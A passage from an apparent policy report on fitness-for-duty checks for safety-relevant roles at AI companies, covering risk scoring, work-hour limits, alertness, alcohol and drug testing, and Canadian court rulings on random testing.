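Fitness checks burden people who have done nothing wrong, so a company should be able to show that a role carries a real risk. This is the main reason to include likelihood in the score, and the legal requirement of immediate danger is another reason when a company wants to test people. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge human oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

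Including likelihood also gives a company credit for its barriers. If only severity counted, Tom would be designated along with Mara, since an unreviewed launch file could do the same damage in either case. The list would then give the company no reason to have anyone review the files.

Companies often combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid that turns two grades such as "critical" and "frequent" into an overall rating such as "high". The matrix can rank risks in the wrong order even when every grade is right. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares two fuel leaks under an earlier version of the military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top grade for frequency, so the matrix rates the larger spill as a high risk and the smaller one as medium. But the leak with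 the smaller spills loses more than 52 pounds a week, over five times as much as the other.

The same reversal could occur in AI roles, because the people who make the most decisions often risk causing the least harm with each one. An explicit estimate lets a sceptic see which number to challenge, though it is still uncertain.

### Choosing a rule

The two rules give different lists for the three invented roles. If the company designates every role that could cause extreme harm, it includes only the approver, even though the responder's impairment adds an uncaught error every two years. If it also designates roles that could cause serious harm, it includes all three, even though the researcher's errors are almost always caught. With a combined score and a threshold of 2, it includes the approver and the responder.

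A threshold of 2 means that the company designates any role in which impairment would add the equivalent of at least two minor incidents a year. No calculation can show that 2 is right, but one practical way to choose a threshold is to score a few roles that almost everyone would put on the list and a few that nobody would, then set it between the two groups' scores. The company should set the threshold before scoring the disputed roles, or managers will be tempted to move it whenever they dislike a result.

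The combined score should be the main rule, because it identifies roles like the responder's and gives companies credit for barriers. It is much less reliable for the most extreme harms. A company can check its estimate for the responder against several years of incident reports, but checking its estimate for the approver would take a century. Roles that could cause extreme harm should therefore go on the list whatever their score, unless the company can show that independent barriers would stop the error. This applies the microreactor proposal's burden of proof only where a mistaken estimate would matter most.

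The company still has to decide which checks an approver designated under this exception should face. Ten decisions a year are easy to schedule, and delaying a release is usually harmless, so the company might deal with most of the risk by holding approval meetings on weekday mornings and letting any tired member postpone the vote.

### Harms that nobody can estimate well

One objection applies to both rules. If experts can't estimate catastrophic harm from AI, a weight of 1,000 is only a guess, and so is the decision to call a harm extreme.

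The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows how hard such estimates are. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The average for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or weapons design, was 21.5 percent (95 percent interval 16.9 to 26.4).

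The narrow interval measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not the accuracy of its forecasts. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and they warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10 percent line. Experts may also have had different harms in mind, since a large financial loss is easier to quantify than damage to democracy. The question was about the whole world, so a company can't divide 21.5 percent by the number of model releases to find the chance that its own approver will cause a disaster.

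The survey is still a reason to score extreme harm rather than dismiss it as far-fetched. But a company would do better to use its own safety tests to estimate what its model can do than to borrow a global forecast. If the tests show that the model gives no useful help with weapons, the approver's worst credible harm may be serious or major. If the tests are inconclusive, the company should use the higher level and say that it doesn't know.

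The company can also try several values for a weight. Changing only the approver's weight from 100 to 10,000 moves the score from 1 to 100. Those scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 2, so the company can't use the threshold to decide that case. Raising the researcher's weight from 10 to 30 would bring the score to only 1.5, which is still below the threshold. The company should spend its time on the numbers that could change a decision.

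Errors that a barrier catches are useful evidence too. In the invented example, impairment leads the researcher to make five extra errors a year, and the reviewers catch almost all of them. The company can count the errors that reviewers find and check whether more of them come from late-night work. It should grade each error by the harm that error could have caused. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm from an exposed database at level 2 or 3, and the potential harm if someone had exploited it at level 4 or 5.

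### A list that includes everyone

Any role in an AI company could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. A recruiter might hire a careless engineer, or a technical writer might leave a warning out of a manual. If severity were the only criterion, every role would be on the list for fitness-for-duty checks. The list would then be useless, and the checks would be hard to justify to the people on it.

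Worst credible harm is narrower than worst imaginable harm. Assessors can write out the steps from one person's lapse to the accident and name everyone else who would have to fail along the way. For the recruiter's lapse to cause an accident, the problem would have to go unnoticed through interviews, months of supervised work, code review and testing. The approver may only need to overlook a failed safety test for the release to go out. If assessors can't write a plausible path from lapse to accident, they should leave the role off the list.

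This method could exclude too many roles if assessors treat every colleague as a reliable barrier. They should count a barrier only if someone has tested it, for example by planting errors.

### When the whole team is exhausted

The estimate for the researcher depends on reviewers catching 99 errors in 100. Suppose the company got that figure from two reviewers who each miss one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, only one error in 100 will get past both.

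In the weeks before a launch, however, the reviewers may be as tired as the researcher. If each then misses four errors in ten, both will miss 16 in 100, even if their misses are otherwise unrelated. If all of the researcher's impaired decisions fall in those weeks, the extra uncaught errors rise from 0.05 to 0.8 a year, and the score rises from 0.5 to 8. The researcher's score, previously the lowest, is then higher than the responder's. Even if only half fall in those weeks, the score is about 4, which is above the threshold.

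The last number in the formula therefore has to be the chance that barriers fail when the person is impaired. The barriers' average failure rate over the year is unsuitable because it includes quiet weeks when everyone is rested.

The same problem could weaken the second check on the responder. If a colleague on the same night shift does the check, she might catch only 20 percent of the errors that get past the existing barriers, instead of 80 percent, and the responder's score would fall only from 5 to 4. An automatic limit on what the agent can do would be more dependable because software doesn't get tired, although the person who sets the limit might be tired when setting it.

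Exhausted teams are a reason to score some roles twice, once for ordinary weeks and once for launches and emergencies. The company might designate the researcher's role only during a launch, or make sure that one of the reviewers has had the weekend off.

### A completed designation record

A company should write down each decision in enough detail for an outsider to follow it. The record is about the role, so it should not include the names or medical details of the people who hold it. The numbers in this example are invented.

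| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | On-call responder for AI agents; ten engineers share the rota |
| Critical task | Decide whether to stop an agent after an alert, about 200 times a year |
| Worst credible harm | The responder dismisses a real alarm, and the agent damages one outside organisation's live systems |
| Level and weight | Serious, 10 |
| Speed | Damage starts within minutes, so the daily log review doesn't count as a barrier |
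| Reversibility | The organisation can normally restore its systems from backups within a week |
| Barriers | An automatic traffic limit stopped half of the runaway agents in tests; it doesn't depend on anyone being awake |
| Estimate | 200 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.5 extra uncaught errors a year; score 5 |
| Range | 0.6 to 28, if all the uncertain numbers are too high or all are too low |
| Decision | Safety-sensitive, because the score is above the threshold of 2 |
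| Why not safety-critical | The traffic limit acts without the responder, and the agents can reach only a few outside systems |
| Objection | Two engineers thought 0.05 too high; the assessors kept it because paging records show repeated calls on the same night |
| What would change the decision | A second automatic check that catches 80 percent of the remaining errors would cut the score to 1 |

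The range comes from setting the share of impaired decisions between 0.02 and 0.10, the rise in error rate between 0.05 and 0.20, and the chance that no barrier works between 0.3 and 0.7. It is unlikely that all three numbers are wrong in the same direction, but the range is too wide to put much weight on the exact figure of 5. An engineer who thinks the designation is unfair can see that paging records would be the best evidence against it.

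The entry on tiers needs its own reasons because a role's tier can't be determined from its score. The approver's score is twice the responder's, but the responder's actions take effect much sooner. If the agents could reach a hospital's live systems and there were no traffic limit, the responder would belong in the safety-critical tier.

Roles left off the list also need a record. The researcher's record should state that the decision depends on having two rested reviewers. A manager who sends both reviewers to work on a launch can then see that the reason for leaving the researcher off no longer holds.

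## Choosing fitness-for-duty measures for each role

After a company designates a role, it has to choose which measures to use. It could have a colleague check the work, shorten the shifts, or ask the person in the role for a urine sample. Measures that intrude more on private life don't always prevent more accidents, so it makes sense to start with the least intrusive and stop when the remaining risk is low enough. Whether the law allows a particular test is a separate question.

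### Changing the task

If a colleague rewrites Mara's software so that an empty list of test machines means no machines, leaving the list empty does no harm, whether the person who does it is exhausted, drunk or new to the job. The company can also limit the traffic an agent may send, or end every run after an hour unless somebody renews it. If nobody acknowledges an alert within five minutes, the system can pass it to a second person. That protects against a night monitor who has fallen asleep or collapsed, and nobody has to ask about her health.

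A second approver can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw when writing the software. She should be rested, and she needs the authority to refuse and enough time to read the launch file itself, since the author's summary may repeat the author's mistake.

Waiting for a second approver is usually harmless before a launch but could be dangerous in an emergency. The company can let any one person stop a system and require two people, neither of whom reports to the other, to restart it. Under that rule, the research director who had been drinking at a wedding could not have restarted the agent just by giving the on-call engineer an order. Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and the company has to accept them without blaming anyone, or people will hesitate the next time.

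### Limits on hours and relief staff

US nuclear plants have detailed limits for the people who operate, maintain or guard a reactor, among others. The eCFR's *Work hours* gives these figures:

| Period | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | 26 hours of work |
| Any 7 days | 72 hours of work |
| Between two work periods | A break of 10 hours, or 8 if a crew is changing its shift pattern |
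| Any 9 days | One break of at least 34 hours |
| Up to 6 weeks | An average of 54 hours a week, or a minimum number of days off |

The minimum number of days off depends on the length of the shift. People on 8-hour shifts need an average of one day off a week, and people on 10-hour shifts need two. On 12-hour shifts, maintenance workers need two, operators two and a half, and security staff three. During the first 60 days of a planned or unplanned shutdown, operators working on it need not meet the weekly average, but they must still have three days off in every 15. AI companies could use a similar rule before a launch to allow more work while still ensuring some rest.

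All work for the company counts toward the limit on working hours, including work that isn't safety-sensitive. An engineer who has spent nine hours in meetings has therefore used nine hours of that limit before an evening of watching alerts.

The limits reduce the chance that someone is tired, but they don't measure whether anyone has slept. They would not have stopped Mara, who made her mistake at the end of a 16-hour day. An AI company should treat 16 hours as the outer limit for any work and set a tighter one for dangerous tasks. It might require anyone who has worked for 12 hours to get a rested colleague's approval before a launch. The 12-hour figure is a judgement, since none of the experiments tested a particular limit.

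The eCFR also leaves a gap for on-call work. It lets plants ignore short, unscheduled work from home, such as technical help by phone, if it totals no more than about 30 minutes in a single break. A plant could therefore count a night as unbroken rest even if someone took ten-minute calls at one, three and five in the morning. An AI company should count how often it wakes people as well as how long they work, and give an engineer the next morning off after a badly interrupted night.

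Plants can waive the limits for an individual, but only after a face-to-face assessment no more than four hours before the extra work begins. According to the eCFR, they must also record the circumstances, the work and period covered, and the reasons for the waiver. This written record is a good safeguard for AI companies to copy, because a manager who has to explain why an exhausted engineer must stay may find that someone else can do the job.

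A company can only keep to limits on hours if it has enough people. A week has 168 hours, so three people who cover one alert desk around the clock work 56 hours each, which is above the nuclear average. Four people work 42 hours each, but if one is away for six weeks, the other three must work 56. A company with too few people will probably break its own limits or encourage staff to record fewer hours than they work.

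### Letting people say that they are unfit

A monitor may know that she has a migraine, or that a new medication makes her drowsy, long before anyone else notices. The company will find out only if she can say so without losing pay or a promotion.

If someone at a US nuclear plant is working beyond the usual limits under a waiver and says they are too tired to do covered work safely, the eCFR's *Self-declarations* (2008) requires the plant to take them off that work immediately. If other rules forbid leaving the post empty, the plant must act at once to relieve them. They must then have a break of at least 10 hours before returning to covered work, and can do other work in the meantime only if a fatigue assessment finds them fit for it. For the new class of reactor licences, the eCFR's *General provisions for facilities licensed under 10 CFR part 53* also requires a written procedure for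 handling such declarations.

People called in unexpectedly need different rules, because they had no reason to stay sober. The eCFR's *Written policy and procedures* bans alcohol for at least five hours before someone arrives at a nuclear plant. When the plant calls people in for unscheduled work, it must ask whether they feel fit and whether they have drunk alcohol in those five hours. If they have, the plant must use a breath test or another check to determine whether they are fit, but it may not punish them for drinking. In an emergency, it can still use someone who may be impaired if it sets conditions on their work.

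US public transport has a stricter rule for people who know they are on call. J. J. Keller's *Pre-duty use* reproduces the regulation, which requires employers to forbid alcohol during an employee's specified on-call hours and to give the employee a chance, when called in, to admit to drinking and being unable to work.

An AI company needs both rules. It can ask the engineer on this week's paid rota not to drink, but it can't reasonably ask that of a database expert who is at a party on her night off when the engineer phones her for help. If she has been drinking, she can give advice while the sober engineer decides what to do and types the commands.

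Self-declaration fails when people don't know they are impaired, as can happen after weeks of short nights. It also fails when people are afraid to speak up. If an on-call team has had a year of broken nights and nobody has asked for relief, the manager should suspect that the team doesn't trust the promise that they won't be penalized.

### Behavioural observation

Supervisors and colleagues can sometimes see problems that a worker doesn't notice or won't admit. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission suggests looking for signs of alcohol or drug use in ordinary situations such as briefings, shift handovers and one-to-one meetings. The signs include the smell of someone's breath, unusual speech and reckless behaviour. Before a supervisor sends a worker for a mandatory assessment because of these signs, the supervisor and at least one other person should speak to the worker face to face and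 go through a checklist. An alcohol or drug test on reasonable grounds also needs two people, including a supervisor, to verify the grounds independently, which makes it harder for a manager to use a test against someone they dislike.

Supervisors seem to pick out the right people by observation more often than they would by chance. In every branch of US transport that a National Academies report covered, reasonable-cause tests had a higher share of positive results than any other kind of test. That share doesn't show how many impaired people supervisors missed, because they don't order these tests for people who look fine.

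Colleagues may also influence how much people drink. *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions* describes an earlier review in which peer-based programmes reduced behaviour related to alcohol use. Spotting a drowsy colleague is a separate benefit and is harder to achieve. Slow answers, repeated questions and forgotten steps are probably more useful signs of fatigue than slurred speech.

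When staff work from home, nobody can smell alcohol on them, and signs of impairment are easier to hide in a written chat. A company can require a live call at each handover, in which the outgoing monitor explains the open alerts and the incoming monitor repeats them back. A muddled reply is a reason to ask more questions. The call is useful even when both people are well, because the outgoing monitor can also mention any silenced alerts.

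### Short alertness tests

In the psychomotor vigilance task, a person watches a screen for several minutes and presses a button in response to signals that appear at irregular intervals. Software records how quickly she reacts and how often she fails to react in time. The employer can then compare these results with her results when rested, which is fairer than using one standard for everyone because people differ so much in how they cope with lost sleep. The test can detect a loss of attention whatever the cause, without revealing whether it was a crying baby or a medical condition.

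A short test may still pass someone who is unfit for a long watch. After 18 hours awake, participants in the experiment with the dots were only about 5 percent slower on a simple reaction test, but they noticed far fewer missing flashes. Someone with a long-standing sleep debt may also pass at the start of a shift and become unfit before it ends. And if the company compares each person with her own rested results, someone who expects to need an easier standard later can do badly on purpose when those results are recorded.

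False alarms are a bigger problem than they first appear. Suppose a company tests 1,000 people, of whom 1 percent are impaired. The test catches 95 percent of impaired people (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of fit people (its specificity). These numbers are invented, and real alertness tests may well be less accurate.

| Result | Impaired | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
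| Negative | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 positive results, or 16 percent, are correct. Fit people outnumber impaired people 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the fit produces most of the positives. A fit person who took this test before each of 220 shifts a year would fail about 11 times.

The same test is much more informative when there is a reason for concern. If supervisors test only people who seem unwell, and half of those people are impaired, 95 percent of those who fail will be impaired. If supervisors test everyone, retesting those who fail would raise that share from 16 to 78 percent, but only if errors on the two tests are independent. Someone who failed because of a stiff hand, for example, would probably fail again.

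An employer should therefore treat a failed alertness test as a reason to talk to the person and perhaps change her tasks for that shift, not as grounds for discipline. It also isn't sensible to make an engineer take the test at three in the morning while an AI agent is attacking a clinic.

### Breath tests for alcohol

A breath test gives an immediate answer about one cause of impairment. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission sets three ranges, in milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood:

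| Result | What the plant does |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | Nothing; the test is negative |
| 20 to 39 | Takes the worker off safety duties until an assessment finds the worker fit |
| 40 or more | Treats the result as a breach of policy, takes the worker off safety duties and sends the worker for a substance abuse evaluation |

A reading of 20 equals a blood alcohol concentration of 0.02%, so both limits are below the 0.05% that researchers used in the comparisons with fatigue. The Canadian regulator recommends a second test to confirm any reading of 20 or more. Testers must be independent of the workers they test.

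The middle range is worth copying because it treats safety separately from discipline. Someone with a reading of 25 the morning after a party shouldn't start a dangerous task, but the reading alone isn't a breach of policy. A worker with a reading of 40 or more can't return to safety duties until a qualified health professional recommends it.

A negative alcohol test doesn't prove that someone is fit for duty, because impairment can last after the alcohol has left the blood. The test also doesn't account for lack of sleep, which makes the effects of alcohol worse.

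Breath tests are hard to arrange for somebody at home, because even if the company sends out a device, someone has to make sure that the right person uses it correctly. The Department of Transportation's *Limitation on alcohol use by transportation workers* (1994) has a simpler solution for when an employee shows signs of drinking and the employer can't get a test. The employee stays off safety-sensitive work for eight hours, or until a test gives a result below 0.02. An AI company with relief staff can do the same for an engineer who sounds drunk on the phone.

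### Drug tests

A drug test takes longer and reveals more about a person's private life. Canadian nuclear plants can use urine or oral fluid, which is mostly saliva. A laboratory first screens the sample with a quick chemical test, then confirms any positive with a more precise method. Because the laboratory can confirm that a drug is present but can't establish why, a medical review officer, usually a doctor, lets the person explain the result before the employer hears about it. If the person has a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription, the officer doesn't report a verified positive, though the person may still need a fitness assessment.

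The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission has laboratories confirm cannabis in urine by testing for a substance the body makes from the drug, and in oral fluid by testing for the active drug itself. Oral fluid is therefore the better guide to recent use, but neither sample can prove impairment. The Commission's drug list includes cocaine, opiates, amphetamines, cannabis and some sedatives, but not the allergy tablets that make some people drowsy.

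The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year as attempts to cheat the test. Most involve a sample that didn't come from the person's body, such as synthetic urine. People can substitute a sample because they normally give urine in private. A collector can watch someone give oral fluid without embarrassing anybody, and the commission has proposed allowing oral fluid for every kind of test.

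Laboratories make mistakes too. US nuclear plants test them with disguised samples whose contents are known, normally at least ten every quarter, and each year some laboratories get results wrong. Causes include staff not following procedures and badly prepared chemicals. Some of these mistakes were false negatives, so a clean result can be wrong.

The main weakness of testing for AI work is that it can be slow. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, plants may use a portable test that gives an immediate result, but only for random tests and after incidents, and a laboratory has to check any result that isn't negative. A full result can arrive after the person has gone back to work, as it did for the reactor operator in Tennessee. A manager deciding whether an engineer can take tonight's shift should judge by the engineer's behavior.

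### Medical and psychological assessment

A medical assessment can find lasting problems that no start-of-shift test would identify, such as a sleep disorder, failing eyesight or a medicine with dangerous side effects. It is also the most intrusive measure, and a good result is weak evidence that a monitor slept the night before a shift months later.

The employer can limit the intrusion by asking about the job instead of the illness. The Canadian Human Rights Commission advises employers who are accommodating someone to give the doctor a description of the duties, the work schedule and whether the position is safety-sensitive. The employer can then ask whether the person is fit to do that job safely, what restrictions she needs, and whether her medication has side effects that would prevent her from doing it. A description such as "works alone from midnight to eight and has five minutes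 to respond to an alert" would help the doctor much more than "software engineer".

Routine medicals make sense for pilots because a pilot's sudden collapse can kill people within seconds. In most AI roles, the system can pass an unanswered alert to someone else. An assessment is therefore usually worth the intrusion only when there is a specific reason for it, such as when an engineer returns after an illness that affected her concentration or has reported several times that she is too tired to work.

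Psychological screening of healthy staff is harder to justify. A questionnaire used to predict which of 1,000 engineers will have a breakdown during a night shift has the same problem with false alarms as the alertness test, and is probably less accurate. Talking with someone whose behaviour has changed is a better use of a psychologist's time.

### How Canada grades the tests

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission doesn't give every designated worker the same tests. Its scheme is a good model for AI companies because it reserves testing without suspicion for the top tier:

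| Test | Safety-sensitive | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Before placement in the role | No | Yes |
| On reasonable grounds | Yes | Yes |
| After a significant incident | Yes | Yes |
| On return to duty and in follow-up, after a substance use disorder | Yes | Yes |
| At random | No | Yes |

The regulator suspended the two tests that apply only to the top tier during the court case. A candidate takes the placement test only after meeting every other requirement for the job. Follow-up tests are unannounced and take place at least every three months for at least two years.

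Each year, the number of random tests a plant carries out must equal at least 25 percent of the number of people in its safety-critical workforce. Everyone in that workforce has the same chance of selection every time, including people who have just been tested. The regulator also recommends testing at night, at weekends and on holidays, so that nobody can learn which shifts are free of testing.

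AI companies would have trouble copying the test that plants use after an incident. A plant should test workers as soon as practicable if something they did, or failed to do, may have contributed to the incident. But an AI agent may attack strangers' servers for hours before anyone notices, and by then the engineer who launched it may have slept and sobered up. Her working hours and the times of her calls will usually be better evidence of her condition at the launch than a late test.

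### Whether random tests deter people

Random testing rarely catches people while they are impaired. At a 25 percent annual rate, a worker takes an average of one test every four years. If he is impaired on 10 of his 220 shifts in a year, the chance that he takes a test on one of those shifts is about 0.25 × 10/220, or 1.1 percent. Doubling the rate to 50 percent would raise that chance to only 2.3 percent. At the 25 percent rate, he would have to continue this pattern for about 60 years before testing had an even chance of catching him while impaired.

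Traces of some drugs last for days, so a worker who uses them is more likely to fail a random drug test than to be tested while impaired. But many of the positive results would come from days when he was fit to work. The case for random testing therefore depends on whether the possibility of a test persuades people to stay sober.

There is some evidence that random testing deters alcohol use. Cochrane's *Does random drug and alcohol testing prevent injuries in workers?* (2020) looked for studies in occupations other than commercial driving and found only one that met its criteria. That study covered 511,745 random alcohol tests at US airlines from 1995 to 2002. In 1998 the minimum share of staff that airlines had to test each year fell from 25 to 10 percent, and the share of positive results rose from 0.07 to 0.11 percent. We would expect a rise if testing deters people, but this one amounts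 to four more positives in every 10,000 tests. The study had no data on injuries, and Cochrane rated the certainty of its evidence as very low.

Alcohol also seems to have played little part in airline accidents during those years. *Alcohol Violations and Aviation Accidents* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2007) estimated that violations accounted for 0.13 percent of accidents. Staff with a violation had 2.56 times the odds of an accident, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.81 to 7.08, so there may be no increase. These figures come from a workforce that already faced random tests, so they can't be used to estimate how much people would drink without them.

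The results for drivers are mixed. Unbound Medicine's *Alcohol and drug screening of occupational drivers for preventing injury* summarises a study of US transport companies that introduced random and reasonable-cause alcohol tests. Injuries immediately fell by 1.25 per 100 workers a year (95 percent interval 0.21 to 2.29), but the long-term downward trend didn't change significantly. Since the companies introduced both kinds of test at once, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the random ones.

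Japan made breath tests compulsory for commercial truck drivers in 2011, at the start and end of work. *Trend in Alcohol-related Crashes Before and After the Introduction of Mandatory Breath Testing Among Commercial Truck Drivers* found that alcohol-related crashes did not fall afterwards. The share of crashes involving alcohol had been falling since 2001 but levelled off at about the time the tests began. One possible explanation in the paper is that most drivers had already responded to tougher drink-driving laws, leaving a few who would not change. Drivers away from the office could also report their own sobriety. These tests were predictable, so the result isn't direct evidence against random testing, but it is a warning to any company that plans to have home workers take a breath test at the start of each shift.

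The evidence for drug testing is weaker still. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of employer‐led interventions for drug misuse* found five studies of whether testing reduces drug misuse. Two found less misuse where employers tested, but they relied on self-reported drug use and compared groups at a single point in time, so the difference may reflect drug users avoiding employers who test. The other three found no relationship. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* also reports weak evidence for drug testing in general, and some support for random alcohol testing in road transport.

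None of this research concerns AI companies, whose small teams would also make random tests easier to predict. A company with 12 people in safety-critical roles would carry out three random tests a year, and after the third, the team might guess that no one would be tested again until January. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed that small plants join a shared testing pool run by an outside administrator.

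Random testing should be a last resort for AI companies. It can't detect fatigue, and the evidence that it prevents accidents is poor. A company might consider random breath tests for a safety-critical role if it has found an alcohol problem that supervision and relief staff haven't solved. The case for random drug tests is much weaker, because a person can test positive without being impaired at work.

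### Measures for each tier of AI role

The table applies these choices to AI work, assuming the law allows the tests. Staff who work from home or are woken by a call have their own column because nobody is there to observe them and people are often groggy for a while after waking.

| Measure | Roles not designated | Safety-sensitive roles | Safety-critical roles | At home or woken on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
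| Task redesign and second approver | Keep the barriers that keep the role off the list | Safe default settings; two people to launch or restart | The same, plus automatic limits that work if the person does nothing | Someone already awake pauses the system first |
| Hours and relief | Ordinary employment limits | Nuclear limits as the maximum; a rested approver for launches after 12 hours at work | The same, with a named relief for every shift | Count every waking; give the next morning off after a broken night |
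| Self-declaration | Open to everyone, without penalty | A question at the start of each shift | The same, repeated before a critical decision | Ask about fitness and recent drinking when the call begins |
| Behavioural observation | Ordinary management | Trained supervisors and colleagues; spoken handovers | The same, with regular contact during the shift | A live call instead of a chat |
| Alertness test | None | Voluntary | A trial on night shifts, with no discipline for failing | Never before an urgent response |
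| Breath test | None | On reasonable grounds, after a serious incident, or on return to work after treatment | The same; random tests only for a proven problem that other measures haven't solved | If nobody can arrange a test, eight hours off duty |
| Drug test | None | On reasonable grounds, after a serious incident, or on return to work after treatment | The same | At a collection site, after somebody else has taken over the work |
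| Medical assessment | None | For a specific concern about the person's ability to do the task | The same; routine only if a sudden collapse could cause harm before anyone took over | Tell the doctor about night calls and working alone |

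## When employers may test for alcohol and drugs or ask about health

A useful test can still be illegal. Courts have decided who may require tests in cases about paper mills, nuclear plants, railways and government offices, and an AI company can learn a good deal from their reasoning. Two Canadian cases seem to contradict each other. In 2013 a mill lost the right to give its workers random breath tests, but in 2024 Canada's nuclear regulator won the right to require random alcohol and drug tests, although nobody had shown that nuclear workers were coming to work impaired.

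### Random tests at a paper mill

In 2006, Irving Pulp & Paper introduced an alcohol and drug policy at its mill in Saint John, New Brunswick, without negotiating with the union. According to Miller Thomson (2013), a law firm, the company counted 334 employees in safety-sensitive positions and planned surprise breath tests for up to 10 percent of them each year. Anyone with a blood alcohol concentration above 0.04% faced discipline and possibly dismissal, and the company could dismiss anyone who refused the test.

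One of the people picked for a random test was Perley Day, who had not had a drink since 1979. His reading was zero, and the union filed a grievance on his behalf. The union challenged only the random tests, not those that followed suspicion, an accident or treatment for substance abuse.

Everyone agreed that the mill was dangerous and that Day's job was safety-sensitive. Malfunctions there could cause catastrophic failures, according to Mondaq's *SCC Rules On Random Alcohol Testing At Pulp And Paper Mill* (2013). But the company had recorded only eight incidents involving alcohol in 15 years, and alcohol had not caused any accidents, injuries or near misses. In the first 22 months of the policy, nobody failed a random test or a test for reasonable cause.

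An arbitration board ruled for the union because it thought the tests would do little or nothing for safety and would seriously intrude on privacy. The low testing rate counted against the company, because a policy that tested so few people would seldom, if ever, catch anyone over the limit. Testing fewer people reduces the number whose privacy is invaded, but it also weakens the case for testing those who are still selected.

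New Brunswick's Court of Appeal sided with the company, holding that an employer could impose random alcohol tests in any dangerous workplace without evidence of a drinking problem. The Supreme Court of Canada then ruled for the union, six to three, in *Communications, Energy and Paperworkers Union of Canada, Local 30 v. Irving Pulp* (2013), usually known as *Irving*. The majority held that danger is only the starting point for weighing safety against privacy and doesn't by itself justify random testing. York University's *Random Drug and Alcohol Testing in the Workplace Given Parameters* (2014) quotes the ruling, which described the danger that drinking added at the mill as a "very low incremental risk".

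The majority decided only whether the board's decision was reasonable, not whether the tests were justified, and it compared that decision with many earlier ones by labour arbitrators. Under a standard that dates from 1965, a rule that an employer imposes without the union's agreement must be reasonable and consistent with the collective agreement. When a rule affects privacy, arbitrators weigh the employer's need for it against the intrusion, and they can consider whether something less intrusive would work.

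The three dissenting judges accepted that an employer needs evidence of an alcohol problem before it tests at random. They objected that the board had demanded evidence of a serious problem, and of a link between drinking and accidents or near misses. They called the second demand "patently absurd" because an employer shouldn't have to wait until somebody gets hurt.

That objection is strong where accidents are rare and very severe. A company can't wait for a few thefts of dangerous model weights before protecting them. But the dissenters would still have required evidence of drinking at work, and eight incidents in 15 years is not much. Those incidents happened before the policy, so the tests can't explain why there were so few.

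### Tests that Canadian arbitrators allow

*Irving* left employers with considerable room to test individuals. In a dangerous workplace, an employer can generally test someone in a safety-sensitive position in three situations:

- it has reasonable cause to believe that the person is impaired on duty;
- the person was directly involved in an accident or a significant incident;
- the person is returning to work after treatment for substance abuse.

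The employer doesn't have to try other measures first. In the third situation, it can also test the person at random, usually for two years, on terms it has negotiated with the union.

An employer and a union can agree on wider random testing if they do so expressly. The arbitrator Michel Picher said this in a case about random drug tests at an oil refinery in Nanticoke, Ontario. Both sides accepted that the refinery was highly safety-sensitive, but Picher rejected the tests because there was no evidence of a substance abuse problem there. He thought an employer might be able to justify random tests for a time if it could prove that an "out-of-control drug culture" was taking hold.

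Employers in non-union workplaces must also justify random tests by the particular risks of the workplace, although the Supreme Court of Canada noted that cases from these workplaces arise under human-rights statutes and follow different steps. An AI company would need more than a general statement that advanced AI is dangerous. It would need something like the designation record for the on-call responder, which names the task, the harm and the barriers.

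### Random tests at nuclear plants

The nuclear case concerned pre-placement and random tests, which the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission requires only for safety-critical workers. Six workers and their unions argued that these tests violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. Their main argument relied on section 8, which protects people from unreasonable search or seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Power Workers' Union v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2024).

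The judges first considered how much privacy the workers could reasonably expect. Taking breath, urine or saliva is a seizure, and the workers kept some protection because a sample reveals personal information. But the judges thought the workers' expectation was lower than usual because they hold critical jobs in a highly regulated and dangerous industry. The judges compared the workers with drivers the police stop for a roadside breath test.

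Canada's nuclear statute doesn't mention random drug testing, so the judges inferred the power to require it from the regulator's duty to prevent unreasonable risk and its authority to attach conditions to licences. They relied partly on an earlier case in which the Supreme Court had inferred a teacher's power to search students from the duty to keep order in a school.

Finally, the tests had to be reasonable. The unions pointed out that there was no evidence of an impairment problem at nuclear sites. The judges accepted this, but they also accepted years of research that had found gaps in how plants detected impairment, including how supervisors observed behaviour. They thought the regulator did not have to wait, because "one nuclear incident may be one too many".

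The consequences for the worker also mattered. The regulator's rules remove anyone who fails a test from critical duties but impose no discipline, and a worker can challenge a drug result before the employer learns of it.

The unions replied that an employer could still dismiss someone after a positive test. The judges called this speculative because court orders had kept the tests from starting during the case. This is probably the least secure part of the ruling, since the argument will no longer be speculative if a plant dismisses someone. The judges accepted that the worker could then ask a court to review the decision.

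On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the law firm BLG's *Drug and alcohol testing in Canada*. The unions had warned that regulators could now demand bodily samples in the name of safety without evidence of an actual threat, under powers that judges infer from general wording. The refusal leaves the 2024 ruling in force, but we can't infer from it what the Supreme Court thinks of those arguments.

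### Why the mill lost and the regulator won

| | Irving's mill | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the random tests | The employer, without the union's agreement | The regulator, as a condition of the plant's licence |
| Who had to take them | Employees in safety-sensitive positions | Safety-critical workers, under 10 percent of the workforce |
| Tests a year | Up to 10 percent of that group | At least 25 percent of that group |
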